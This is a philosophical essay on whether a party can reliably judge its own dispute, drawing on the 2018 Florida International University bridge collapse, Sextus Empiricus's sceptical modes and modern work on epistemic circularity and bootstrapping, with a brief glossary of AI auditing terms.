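# Whether a Party to a Dispute Can Reliably Judge It

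## What it means to be both party and judge

A party to a dispute is someone who holds one of the disputed positions, who gains or loses by the answer, or whose reliability is in question. Sometimes the party also gives the verdict, as when a company certifies its own product or a scientist referees a theory she helped to build. People have long questioned how much such a verdict is worth. Greek sceptics used this problem to argue that nobody could settle a serious disagreement, and lawyers have a maxim, *nemo judex in causa sua*, that no one should be a judge in their own case. More recently it has become a practical question about AI companies, which test the models they sell.

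### A firm and its own bridge

Early in 2018, FIGG Bridge Engineers had to judge a bridge it had designed, an unfinished concrete footbridge for Florida International University in Miami. On February 24, as workers removed the temporary supports and the 174-foot main span carried its own weight for the first time, they heard a loud cracking sound. They found a crack at the north end, where a diagonal strut met the deck. On March 10, a crew set the span on its piers above an eight-lane road and released the tension in the steel rods inside that strut, and the cracking got worse. The builder, MCM, emailed photographs to FIGG on March 12 and called some of the cracks rather large and of concern.

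FIGG's design manager answered the next morning, "We do not see this as a safety issue." That evening he wrote that the firm had looked further and confirmed this. At nine in the morning on March 15, FIGG's engineer of record (the engineer professionally responsible for the design) told the builder, the inspectors, the university and the state transport department that the cracks raised no safety concern. At about 1:46 that afternoon, just after a crew had retightened the rods on FIGG's instructions, the span fell onto the traffic below. Six people died and ten were injured.

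The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to errors in FIGG's calculations. The load on the joint that failed was nearly twice what the designers had calculated, and they had also overestimated the joint's strength. Before the collapse, the cracks had grown to more than 40 times the width engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete.

### Three ways of being a party

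FIGG was a party in three ways. It held a position, having told a worried builder that the cracks were harmless. It had something to gain, since a finding against the design would presumably have lost it money and damaged its reputation. It was also judging its own work, because whether the bridge would stand depended largely on whether FIGG had done its calculations correctly. These features occur together so often that people treat them as one, but each can occur alone, and an argument against trusting a judge with one of them may not apply to a judge with another.

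A person can be a party to a dispute just by holding a position on it. Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, describes two friends who have studied the same weather data with equal care and disagree about the chance of rain tomorrow. If neither has bet on the outcome, each is a party to the question of rain only in the sense of already having an answer. But if one of them goes on to judge which of them misread the data, she is also judging her own performance. People move from the first question to the second without noticing, which helps explain why disagreement with a competent friend is unsettling even when neither person has anything to gain or lose.

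A juror who owns shares in the company on trial is an interested party even before she hears any evidence. She has no opinion to defend yet, and the trial is not about her competence, but one verdict will make her richer. An interested party must have a stake in one particular answer. Someone who badly needs the right answer, whichever it is, has a different kind of stake, which ought to make them careful. FIGG had both kinds, since a repair would embarrass it but a collapse would harm it far more.

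Christensen gives an example of a party who is only under test, a medical resident who has been awake for 27 hours and must work out a drug dose. If he is asked whether he is fit to do it before he opens the patient's chart, he has no disputed answer to defend and gains nothing from choosing one dose over another. He still has to use a tired brain to decide whether his brain is too tired. A pilot in another of Christensen's examples is in a worse position. She is flying high enough to be short of oxygen and must decide whether she has the fuel to reach a more distant airport. Lack of oxygen impairs this sort of judgement but leaves people feeling completely clear-headed, so she can't rely on that feeling. A party in this sense need not be a person. A thermometer can be under test, and so can an AI model asked to grade its own answers.

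### Four questions about one verdict

When people complain that a firm has marked its own homework, the complaint might be about any of these:

1. Is the verdict true?
2. Is the party justified in believing it?
3. Should anyone else believe it?
4. Is it fair, or legitimate, for this party to be the one who decides?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the resident has worked out the correct dose. Christensen holds that the resident should still be less confident in it, because he knows that fatigue impairs people's thinking. Some philosophers disagree. If Christensen is right, full confidence in a verdict can be unjustified even when the verdict is true and the reasoning behind it is faultless. A person can also be justified but wrong, as when an engineer makes every check her profession requires and relies on a steel certificate that a supplier has cleverly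 forged.

A party and an outsider may also be justified in believing different things, because they have different evidence. On the afternoon of March 13, FIGG's engineer of record left a voicemail for the state transport department saying that, from a safety perspective, the firm saw no issue. Even if he had excellent grounds for saying so, the official who played the message had only the message. A designer who had checked the joint and found it sound would have left the same message as one who had overlooked his own mistake. How far the official should have trusted it depends on how often designers in each position say such things, which can be quantified.

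Legitimacy is separate from reliability, since a fair procedure can produce a false verdict and someone with no right to decide can still be correct. The drivers who stopped at a red light under the span had a claim to a say, through public rules, in who decided whether the road stayed open, even if FIGG was good at engineering. Florida's rules for a bridge of this type required a firm with no other part in the project to check the design. FIGG's quality plan had assigned the check to another FIGG office. In June 2016 the state told FIGG that this was not acceptable, and the rule would have applied however good that office was.

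The bridge also shows how a party can end up deciding whether its own work gets an outside review. A change to the design would have needed one. The engineer of record thought that retightening the rods would only return the span to its "pre-existing condition", so it was not a design change and needed no review. The NTSB disagreed because the span now rested on different supports, the cracks had grown, and the joint had shifted. Retightening the rods could not undo any of that, and its outward push on the joint was about 1.6 times its clamping force. Nobody outside the firm had checked the plan before the crew carried it out.

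### Reliability, impartiality and honesty

The less often a judge errs, the more reliable he is, and stating his reliability takes two numbers. If he judges bridges, his rate of false favourable verdicts is the share of unsound bridges he would pass, and his rate of false unfavourable verdicts is the share of sound bridges he would condemn.

A single accuracy figure can hide serious errors. Suppose that 10 bridges in 1,000 are unsound, and a lazy inspector passes all 1,000. He is right 99 percent of the time but misses every unsound bridge. Measuring his accuracy separately for each group reveals the problem, because he is right about 100 percent of the sound bridges and none of the unsound ones. Separate rates matter especially for interested parties, because a stake in one answer tends to raise one rate and lower the other. A designer who is eager to open the road may pass more unsound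 bridges but also raise fewer false alarms.

Both rates depend on the judge's condition and the kind of question. The resident after 27 hours awake counts as a different judge from the resident after a night's sleep. A firm might be very reliable about steel bridges with a truss (a frame of linked triangles) along each side but have no useful record on concrete bridges with a single truss down the middle. FIGG's bridge had the second design, and NTSB researchers could find no other like it. One wrong verdict also does not establish a judge's error rate, because even good judges are sometimes wrong. If most bridges are sound, a bad judge is still right most of the time.

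Impartiality is different from reliability. A person can be impartial in one respect and only between some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who is impartial between job candidates, whom she ranks by merit, and between her children, whom she gives equal care regardless of merit. For a judge of a factual dispute, impartiality means only favouring no side before weighing the evidence. A coin toss meets that standard, but if it were used to decide whether bridges are sound, it would pass half of the unsound ones.

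Louis Berger, the outside firm that reviewed FIGG's bridge design, had no part in the design itself. It first bid $110,000 for a review that included the joints. After competitors offered FIGG lower prices, it agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten. It later told investigators that it had not analysed the joints because of the smaller budget and shorter schedule. The state had never qualified the firm to review complex concrete bridges, although the state's website mistakenly listed it as qualified. Winning the work on price from the firm under review may have compromised Louis Berger's impartiality, but even an impartial reviewer would have missed the error without analysing the joint.

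Honesty, finally, means saying what one believes. On the morning of the collapse, the engineer of record and a colleague walked out onto the span to look at the cracks, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that it was about to fall. He seems to have been sincere, but the joint failed anyway. The written record of the meeting that followed is less clear. The inspection firm, Bolton, Perez and Associates, noted in its minutes that FIGG had assured everyone the span was safe, and that the engineer of record had remarked that "the cracks look more significant in person than on the photographs." FIGG's own minutes leave out the remark and record that no one at the meeting had expressed concern. That may be ordinary selective memory, but someone who had only FIGG's minutes would have come away with a different idea of who had vouched for the bridge.

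### Why distrust the party, and why ask it anyway

The case against letting a party judge its own dispute is that it may be biased or may beg the question by assuming the very point in dispute, and may not notice either fault. Someone can be biased without having a stake in the outcome. Christensen mentions a man who rates a woman's CV slightly below a man's and gains nothing by it, but has strong evidence that people like him undervalue women's CVs. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus thought that a party who judges cannot avoid begging the question. If FIGG's engineers used their original figure for the load on the joint when they looked at the cracks again, they were bound to get something like their original answer, however carefully they worked.

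However, the party often knows the most. The inspectors, the builder and the subcontractor who tightened the rods all referred the cracks to FIGG, and the state's own standards required FIGG to evaluate them. They had reason to rely on FIGG, which had the drawings and the models, while Louis Berger had only seven weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for AI companies, whose statements may draw on a great deal of inside access but lack the credibility of a disinterested source, while outsiders with no interest that could sway their judgement often lack the access they would need to assess the risk. Sometimes there is also no one else to ask. The pilot is alone in the cockpit, and she would not gain any fuel by refusing to judge her own fitness.

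### Terms from the AI industry

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models; Brundage and colleagues include systems no more than a year behind the best. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The AI company Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. Frontier developers can also use it to make the disclosures required by a California law, SB 53, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains.

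A *risk report* is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the report also gives the company's reasoning on whether its models' benefits justify the risks. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, to find the faults before others do.

A *third-party assessment* is an evaluation by people outside the developer, regardless of who chose or paid them. By this definition, Louis Berger was a third party even though FIGG chose and hired it. Anthropic's policy calls for at least one outside reviewer of its risk reports who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". Expertise affects how reliable a reviewer is, candour concerns honesty, and disinterest means having no stake in the outcome. A reviewer can have any one of these without the others.

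## The ancient sceptics' argument that a party cannot judge

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus divided philosophers into three groups by the outcome of their inquiries. The Dogmatists, among whom he named Aristotle, Epicurus and the Stoics, believe they have found the truth. Philosophers of the later Academy hold that nobody can find it. The Pyrrhonists, who included Sextus and took their name from the earlier philosopher Pyrrho, are still looking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), he probably lived in the second or third century CE and belonged to a school of medicine. Historians know almost nothing else about him.

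Pyrrhonism is a skill rather than a set of beliefs. A Pyrrhonist can answer any argument with an opposing one that seems just as convincing. After considering both, he suspends judgement, which means he believes neither answer. People who become sceptics hope to find peace of mind by settling the questions that trouble them, but they find it after failing to settle them and suspending judgement. Sextus compared this to the luck of the painter Apelles, who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right, gave up, threw his sponge at the picture and saw that the mark looked like foam.

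The sceptics had stock patterns of argument, which they called modes. The older set, the Ten Modes, collects cases in which the same thing appears in different ways. The first four concern whoever is judging: the species, the individual person, the sense organ and the judge's condition at the time. In each of these four, Sextus objects at some point that a would-be judge is a party to the dispute.

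### Four judges and why Sextus rejected them

LibreTexts' *Pyrrhonism* reprints the passages in R. G. Bury's translation. Section 59 of Book I is about humans and other animals. Perfumed oil pleases people but repels beetles and bees, and seawater is poisonous to us but enjoyable to fish. Sextus held that we can say how these things appear to us but cannot rank our impressions above a bee's, because we are parties to the dispute and so "rather in need of a judge". He thought a proof would not help, because it would have to appear sound to us. Since we are animals, we would be relying on how things appear to an animal to show that they are as they appear.

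Anyone who asks which philosopher to believe will hear a Platonist recommend Plato and an Epicurean recommend Epicurus. In section 90, Sextus called the Dogmatists "a self-loving class of men" for thinking that they should prefer their own judgement to other people's. If they have already done so, he wrote, they are "begging the question before the judgment is begun". He also refused to let the majority decide, since nobody can visit the whole human race to find out what most people think.

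Sextus argued that an apple, which seems smooth, fragrant, sweet and yellow, may have only one quality, which our senses register in several ways. Or it may have others that we lack the organs to detect, just as a man born blind and deaf would not suspect that anything had a colour or made a sound. Someone might reply that Nature fitted our senses to the things they sense. In section 98, Sextus asked who could judge that, since philosophers disagree about Nature. They would ignore an ordinary person's verdict, and a philosopher would be a party to the dispute, "subject to judgment and not a judge". The same difficulty arises in finding a referee in a small field, where the people who know enough to decide have often taken a side already.

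Sections 112 and 113 concern the judge's condition. Honey tastes sweet to a healthy man, and Sextus believed it tastes bitter to a man with jaundice. People see things when asleep that they do not see when awake. Whoever compares these impressions must be awake or asleep, and sick or well, so he too is a party. Sextus also argued that such a judge will not be impartial, because people assent more readily to what is present to them than to what is not.

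None of these judges has money riding on the answer. They are parties only through their opinions or their senses.

### The argument in steps

Sextus did not number his premises, but the four passages have a common pattern:

1. The same thing appears one way to some and a conflicting way to others.
2. To find out what it is really like, we need someone to judge between the appearances.
3. Every available judge has one of the conflicting appearances.
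4. A judge who has one of them, and prefers it, begs the question.
5. So we must suspend judgement about what the thing is really like.

The sceptics' conclusion applies only to what things are like in themselves. Sextus accepted that honey appeared sweet to him, but doubted whether it was sweet in its own nature.

A Dogmatist can reply to step 4 that he has a proof, so he is not asking anyone to take his word. Sextus answers him in the next passage in LibreTexts, sections 114 to 117. Suppose a man who is awake says that waking life is more real than dreams because it is consistent from one day to the next. He is using coherence as a criterion, a standard for telling true impressions from false ones. If he offers no proof that the criterion is a good one, nobody need accept it. If he does offer a proof, he needs a criterion to judge whether it is sound, and that criterion needs a proof in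 turn. He cannot trust either the proof or the criterion without first having the other, so Sextus concluded that he can trust neither.

This is the ancient problem of the criterion, and modern philosophers face a similar problem when they ask whether a source of belief can be used to show its own reliability. The Stoics answered that some impressions are so clear and so firmly caused by real things that they guarantee their own truth. Sextus replied in Book II that someone who has seen a picture of Socrates, but never Socrates himself, cannot tell whether it is a good likeness. He argued that the mind is in the same position because it has only the impressions it receives from the senses.

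That reply proves less than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes doubting that one has a criterion from lacking one. If the Stoics are right about clear impressions, a sceptic has them too, and would lose them only if his faculties were damaged. Similarly, a party's judgement can be reliable even if the party cannot prove this to an outsider.

### How the Five Modes block the ways out

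Later sceptics compressed the argument about proof into five modes, which another ancient writer, Diogenes Laertius, credits to a certain Agrippa. Sextus Empiricus gives them in sections 164 to 177. Two of them, dispute and relativity, describe the conflict. People disagree, and things appear differently depending on who perceives them and in what surroundings. The other three deal with attempts to resolve it. Anyone who gives a reason for a claim, then a reason for that reason, and so on, must either carry on for ever (infinite regress), come back to something he was trying to prove (circular reasoning), or stop at something he merely assumes (hypothesis).

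Sextus criticized assumptions most harshly. He argued that if a Dogmatist may assume something without proof, his opponent may assume the opposite with equal right. The Dogmatist also makes a true assumption look suspicious by not proving it, while a false one undermines his whole argument. And if assuming something were enough to prove it, he could simply assume his conclusion.

These modes also apply to the natural remedy for a partial judge, which is to find an outside one. Suppose two parties agree to ask a stranger. They need some reason to think she judges well. They could ask an expert to vouch for her, but then someone must vouch for the expert. One party could point out that she has usually agreed with him, but that is circular. Or they could declare her competent, but then anyone who dislikes the verdict can declare someone else competent.

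Machuca (2015), in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement*, discusses Michael Williams's view that people need not prove their beliefs to critics. The philosopher holds that they are entitled to those beliefs until someone gives a definite reason for doubt, and that disagreement alone is not such a reason. Machuca answers that this sets everyday standards of justification against philosophical ones, and that we would need an impartial way to settle that dispute too. But this answer assumes that people must settle every dispute before they may go on believing, which Williams denies. Machuca's better answer is that disagreement with someone equally well informed and capable is itself some evidence of a mistake, as much modern work on disagreement maintains. That gives Williams his definite reason for doubt, but only when the other side meets that standard.

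### Being a party is not the same as being wrong

Some of the conflicts in step 1 are only apparent. Seawater can be bad for people and good for fish without contradiction. Sienkiewicz (2013), in *Five Modes of Scepticism*, notes that people can hold different opinions without disagreeing. If I believe that Pyrrho was a sceptic and you believe that he went to India with Alexander the Great, we can both be right. Sienkiewicz also argues that the only interesting version of the mode of relativity is incompatible with the mode of disagreement, and recommends dropping relativity. The two modes seem to conflict because, if honey is only ever sweet *to* somebody, the healthy man and the sick man do not disagree about its taste.

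Step 3 holds for some disputes but not for many others. Nobody can judge dreams without being either awake or asleep, but a man who has recovered from jaundice has tasted honey both with the disease and without it. Sextus would object that the man is healthy now and will favour what he tastes now. Perhaps he will, but Sextus gives no reason to think this bias is so large that the man's memory is worthless.

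Most of the argument's problems are in step 4. A party can be right, since when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. More importantly, a party need not beg the question. If FIGG's engineers had recalculated the load on the joint by an independent method, they would still have been a party, but they would not have been assuming the answer. Sextus himself makes the charge conditional when he says that the Dogmatists beg the question if they have already preferred themselves. Begging the question is a fault in how someone argues, and a party can avoid it.

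In a long passage about dogs, Sextus argued that a dog's impressions deserve as much credit as a human's. He did this partly to make fun of the Dogmatists, and he took his premises from them. They admitted that dogs have keener senses than people. The Stoic Chrysippus had even described a dog following a scent to a place where three roads meet. The dog sniffs at two of the roads, finds nothing, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Sextus was human, and so by his own account a party to any dispute between humans and dogs, but his argument does not beg the question against the Stoics because it starts from things they already believed.

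### Equal standing

Even if every judge were a party and every party begged the question, it would follow that we should suspend judgement only if we also thought the parties were about equally likely to be right. Julia Annas and Jonathan Barnes make this explicit in their reconstruction of the Ten Modes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. They include the premise that we cannot prefer one situation in which the thing appears over another.

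Sienkiewicz shows why the premise matters with a disagreement between two modern scholars, Anthony Kenny and John Cooper. Aristotle's two main works on ethics share several books, and Kenny and Cooper disagree about which work these books originally belonged to. An onlooker should suspend judgement because of their disagreement only if she has reason to think that they match each other in knowledge, intelligence and lack of bias. Even then, somebody may already have found a decisive reason that neither man recognises, and she should follow that reason if she knows of it.

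Sextus tried to show that the parties are equally credible. His example of the dog partly undermines his case. If dogs smell better than we do, then some impressions deserve more trust than others, and people can find out which, as hunters had done long before Chrysippus. He also argued that sickness gives us no ground for dismissing a sick man's impressions. The Dogmatists blamed those impressions on the mixture of fluids in the sick man's body. Sextus replied that healthy bodies contain a mixture of fluids too, and that being sick is natural for the sick. This shows that having bodily fluids does not by itself discredit anyone, but it leaves open whether the sick man and the healthy man are equally good at telling honey from something else. They could test that by tasting from unmarked jars. Sextus would presumably have demanded a proof that the test was a good one. The party argument would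 then rest entirely on the problem of the criterion, and it would no longer matter whether the taster was a party.

The premise that neither side is preferable is also a problem for the Pyrrhonist, because it is just the kind of theoretical claim he avoids. Benjamin Morison therefore reads the modes differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours his interpretation. On his view, the sceptic answers an argument with a parallel one. If someone says that honey tastes sweet to the healthy and therefore is sweet, the sceptic replies that it tastes bitter to people with jaundice and therefore is bitter. Someone who finds the two arguments equally convincing will stop believing either conclusion, so the sceptic doesn't need to add that neither is preferable. This reading makes Sextus more consistent but narrows what he achieves. The parallel argument works against people whose whole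 case is that a thing looks that way to them, but not against someone who has further evidence, unless the sceptic can match that too.

### If everyone is a party

The passage on animals makes every human being a party, and the passage on waking and sickness makes anyone in any condition one too. If being a party disqualifies someone from judging, nobody can judge. A Pyrrhonist would welcome that conclusion, but it makes the argument useless to people who complain that a firm has judged its own work, because they want someone better placed to judge it. The argument would disqualify FIGG's engineers and anyone who might have checked their figures on the same grounds, so it gives no reason to prefer an outside reviewer to the firm.

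The argument may also undermine its own first step, because Sextus relied on reports to show that appearances conflict. Demophon, Alexander's butler, is said to have shivered in the sun and felt warm in the shade. An old woman of Attica supposedly swallowed thirty drams of hemlock without harm. If no human can judge how things are, it is hard to see how anyone could have established these reports. Sextus said that he was borrowing the examples from the Dogmatists' own collections, so perhaps only they have to defend them.

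A narrower version of the argument still holds. If someone's right to judge depends on the point in dispute, and he has no other support for his verdict, it should not persuade people who doubt that point. This version still allows most parties to give evidence and many of them to judge.

Suspending judgement also leaves open the question of how to act. The Dogmatists' followers asked how a sceptic could live, since he had to eat and keep out of the way of wagons. Sextus said the sceptic went along with nature, feelings such as hunger, custom and the practical arts he had learned. Scholars dispute whether such a sceptic has beliefs. Myles Burnyeat and Barnes think he has none and merely acknowledges how things appear. Michael Frede thinks he has plenty of ordinary beliefs, held because things strike him that way and not because he has argued for them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy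 supports Frede's reading. On either reading, a sceptical official could have closed the road under the bridge because custom or training prompted him to, but Sextus gives him no way of deciding whether that custom or training was correct.

### Whether the sceptic is a party too

The Dogmatists think they can judge, and Sextus seems to say they can't. That appears to make him a party to the dispute, so by his own argument he should not be the one to decide it.

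Sextus replied that he claimed only to be recording how things appeared to him at the moment, "like a chronicler", without insisting that they were so. He also said that the sceptics' set phrases cancel themselves. "All things are false" applies to itself as well, and Sextus thought that the sceptics' "No more" (short for "no more this than that") worked the same way. The sceptic applies it to everything, including the phrase itself, and so has no doctrine left.

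Among recent scholars, Sienkiewicz disagrees with Barnes, who counts the sceptic as a party to any dispute on which he suspends judgement. Sienkiewicz argues that people are in a disagreement only if they give conflicting answers to the same question. Asked whether there is a standard of truth, the Stoics said yes and the poet Xenophanes said no, but the sceptic gives no answer, so he is not a party. He becomes one if the question is instead what attitude people ought to take. Machuca holds that Sextus borrowed his standards of proof from the Dogmatists, who rejected circular and endless arguments, so they, rather than Sextus, must accept the result.

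These replies may clear Sextus of inconsistency, but they raise the question of why anyone else should care how things appeared to him. Machuca points out that a student can find an argument convincing even when she knows that her professor thinks it unsound. That seems right, and it counts against the original objection to parties, because if an argument can be good whoever presents it, a Dogmatist's argument can be good even though he is a party. Sienkiewicz argues that a sceptic can use the modes one at a time, out of habit, but that only a Dogmatist could combine them into a system that no claim can escape, because doing so requires theoretical beliefs about what counts as a good reason.

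### Undecided and undecidable disputes

Sextus often calls a dispute *anepikritos*, which can mean that nobody has decided it, that nobody can decide it as things stand, or that nobody could ever decide it. Only the last meaning would make the search for truth pointless. Sienkiewicz rejects that meaning because Sextus often adds "up to now" or "still", and because anyone who claimed that no reason could ever settle a question would be as dogmatic as the Academics. Machuca (2011), in *The Pyrrhonian Argument from Possible Disagreement*, agrees about the meaning but keeps the translation "undecidable", because the sceptic has tried to choose a side and so far been unable to.

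A few passages suggest instead that some disputes can never be settled. Sextus says that physicists will never stop fighting over what the senses reveal, "as long as water runs and tall trees grow". Machuca attributes this to careless emphasis, which is plausible, since an observer can expect people to keep quarrelling without thinking that their question has no answer. If he and Sienkiewicz are right, suspending judgement is provisional. *The Ancient Sceptic Attitude and Disagreement* also concludes that nobody has to suspend judgement indefinitely, because two sides that today's evidence supports equally need not remain equally supported.

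Sextus was less cautious when he had no opposing argument. In sections 33 and 34, he says that a sceptic who cannot refute a Dogmatist's argument should remember that the Dogmatist's own theory was unknown before the founder of his school was born. A counter-argument may likewise exist that nobody has found yet. Elsewhere he applies the same idea to making the cleverest person who has ever lived our judge. Someone cleverer might be born later and disagree, and someone cleverer still after that, so we would have to wait for ever.

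Critics object that this does not fit the sceptic's method, which needs two arguments of equal weight, because here one of them is missing. Machuca replies that the possibility of a counter-argument is itself a second argument, and that the sceptic may find it as strong as the Dogmatist's. That would be odd, because a counter-argument might turn up against any claim. If the mere possibility can balance a strong case, it can balance a weak one just as well, and it no longer matters how good the evidence is. An engineer who had checked every joint in a bridge and one who had glanced at the drawings would both have to suspend judgement about whether it would stand.

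## Testing a source of belief by using it

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) thought that using reason to prove reason reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* points out, so the answer doesn't show which he is.

A logic puzzle in Barnett's (2013) *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* makes the difficulty more exact. A visitor comes to an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" A knight will say yes, and so will a knave, because the correct answer for him is no. A fool will say yes half the time. If the visitor initially thought the three kinds equally likely, a yes should raise his confidence that he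 has met a knight only from one in three to two in five. The increase comes only from the chance that a fool would have said no. Knight and knave remain equally likely.

### Perception checked by perception

Descartes tried to prove that his faculties were trustworthy by arguing that God exists and would not deceive him. Reid objected that if those faculties could mislead Descartes, they could mislead him in that argument too. Any such proof, in Reid's words, takes the faculties' "own testimony for their veracity". In *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, Alston (1985) considered this one of Reid's most valuable ideas, and he worked it out in detail a year later.

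Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it gives mostly true beliefs in the situations people normally meet. The simplest way is a track-record argument. You look out of the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. I check by looking for myself. I could set up a camera instead, but then someone has to look at the photograph, and if a machine reads it, someone has to look at the machine. Suppose I check a large sample of such beliefs and find that 97 percent are true. I conclude that perception is reliable, but I have used perception to check every belief in the sample.

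Less direct arguments that a source of belief is reliable also use that source. Perception seems to be reliable because it lets us predict events, and because independent observers usually agree about what is in front of them. But we find out whether a prediction came true by looking, and we learn that observers agree by listening to them.

Alston calls an argument logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. The track-record argument is not circular in this way, because "Perception is reliable" is not among its premises. Each premise is only that someone formed a certain belief and that it was true. Alston calls an argument *epistemically circular* if we must rely on the truth of its conclusion in order to accept its premises. We may rely on it only in practice, as when someone who trusts her eyes acts as if they were reliable, even if she has never considered whether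 they are.

Alston argues that this kind of argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch, with no reason to distrust one's eyes, is enough to justify believing that it is there. Then a person can be justified in accepting all the premises before she has any justified opinion about perception in general, and she can infer the conclusion from them. A critic might insist that she first needs a justified belief that her eyes are reliable. Alston asks why seeing the bird together with that belief would then be enough, without a further belief that this combination is reliable, and so on without end. Some condition must eventually be enough to justify a belief, whether or not anyone has justified relying on that condition, and Alston sees no reason to require more than seeing the bird with no reason for distrust.

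The argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because that person will doubt the premises. It also can't give someone complete assurance by justifying everything she relies on. If she keeps asking what entitles her to each premise, she soon has to give the reliability of perception as a reason, and her argument becomes logically circular. Alston compares justifying a belief to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any one belief as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down every rope we use.

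Alston admitted in a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the same defence works for crystal-ball gazing. If crystal balls are reliable, their track record can show that they are. People who ask whether a source is reliable usually want to tell good sources from bad ones, and the defence doesn't help them do that.

### A hundred readings of a fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example that makes the problem harder to live with. Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she has no evidence about whether it is accurate, and no other way of knowing how much fuel she has. Suppose that she does the following every morning for a hundred days:

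1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She believes, because of the reading, that the tank is full.
3. She notes that the gauge and the tank agree.

The reading changes from day to day, but she always notes that the two agree. On the hundredth day she concludes that the gauge is accurate because it has been right all hundred times.

Vogel called this *bootstrapping* and used it to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Each of Roxanne's steps seems to meet that standard. Her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable. The third belief follows logically from the other two, and her conclusion is an ordinary generalisation from a large sample. Yet she has never checked the gauge against anything else, such as a dipstick in the tank.

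Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can justify a person's beliefs before the person has grounds for thinking the source reliable. Alston's defence of perception depends on that possibility.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum shows that bootstrapping can work without the generalisation at the end, which may look like the weak step. Suppose Roxanne somehow knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. Then she needs only one reading. If the gauge reads full, she can infer that the tank is full, so the gauge is right today, and therefore that it is always right.

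Barnett also argues that it is hard to accept Roxanne's early steps and reject her later ones. If she may believe both that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full, she can hardly remain neutral about whether the reading is correct. If she may believe that the gauge has made no mistakes so far, it is hard to see how she could remain neutral about whether it is accurate. He therefore thinks she goes wrong on the first morning, when she believes the gauge without any prior reason to think it reliable.

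### A test that could not have failed

Titelbaum objects instead that Roxanne can predict, before she starts, that she will record an agreement every morning, whatever the gauge reads. He supposes that her brother may drive the car or add fuel each day before she checks, so that no run of readings could look suspicious. She would then record a hundred agreements whether the gauge was always right or always wrong.

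Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Roxanne was certain to record a hundred agreements whether or not the gauge worked, so she should be no more confident in it on the last morning than on the first. Checking the gauge against a dipstick could give her evidence. If a faulty gauge had a one in five chance of matching the stick on any given day, it would have only a 1 in 125 chance of matching it three days running.

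Titelbaum calls an inquiry like Roxanne's a *no-lose investigation*. By definition, the investigator is not justified in believing a claim before she starts. She also knows that she will not end up with justification for believing the claim false, and that if it is true, she will end up with justification for believing it. Titelbaum holds that a correct theory of justification allows no such investigations, apart from a few odd cases such as those involving memory loss. He connects this with Karl Popper's view that a theory can be tested only if it could be shown to be false.

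Whether a procedure is a real test depends on what the investigator knows beforehand. A man drilling above an oil field will strike oil, but his drilling is a real test because, as far as he knows, the hole might be dry.

In Titelbaum's example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to tell true stories of his conquests if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he has not. The jester is a seducer and tells true stories, but the king has no more reason to believe the rumour than before, because he knew he would hear such stories whether or not it was true.

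Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis but doubted it, because some checks that can have only one result seem legitimate. A person who checks whether she is conscious, for example, can only find that she is. Titelbaum replies that this case does not meet his first condition, because anyone able to make the check is already justified in believing that she is conscious. That seems right. Roxanne's procedure is objectionable because it appears to give her justification she lacked, with no risk of an unfavorable result.

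However, Titelbaum thinks that non-sceptics who rule out no-lose investigations probably have to give up one of two attractive ideas. One is that people are justified in believing whatever follows from their justified beliefs. The other is externalism, roughly the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer cannot detect, such as the accuracy of a gauge she has never checked.

### Trusting something first

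Roxanne's case suggests a rule that nobody should trust a source before checking it independently. The rule is easy to follow with a gauge, because we can look at a dipstick instead. If it applied to every source, we would have to check our eyesight with something else, and then check that too. Since we have a limited number of faculties, we would eventually return to one we had already used, much as Sextus's Dogmatist used a proof to support his criterion and the criterion to support his proof.

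Reid thought we should stop trying to test our faculties without relying on them. He argued that a sceptic who doubts his senses but trusts his reasoning is choosing arbitrarily, since both "came out of the same shop", and that one who trusts neither has no way to argue. More recently, Richard Foley has defended a similar view about self-trust. However carefully someone investigates her own faculties, she has to use them to do it, so she must trust herself to some extent without having checked that she is reliable.

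Reid and Foley seem to be right that we have to trust some faculty in order to check any, but it doesn't follow that we can check a faculty only by trusting that same faculty. Alston thinks it plausible that perception as a whole, memory and reasoning are basic, meaning that we can't check any of them without relying on it. Narrower sources are not basic. We can check a fuel gauge with a dipstick and one person's eyesight against another's, so the fact that some trust is unavoidable doesn't excuse anyone from checking such sources. Nor does it show that the faculties we have to rely on are accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sceptic can agree that it is practical to rely on them.

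### Harmless and harmful circles

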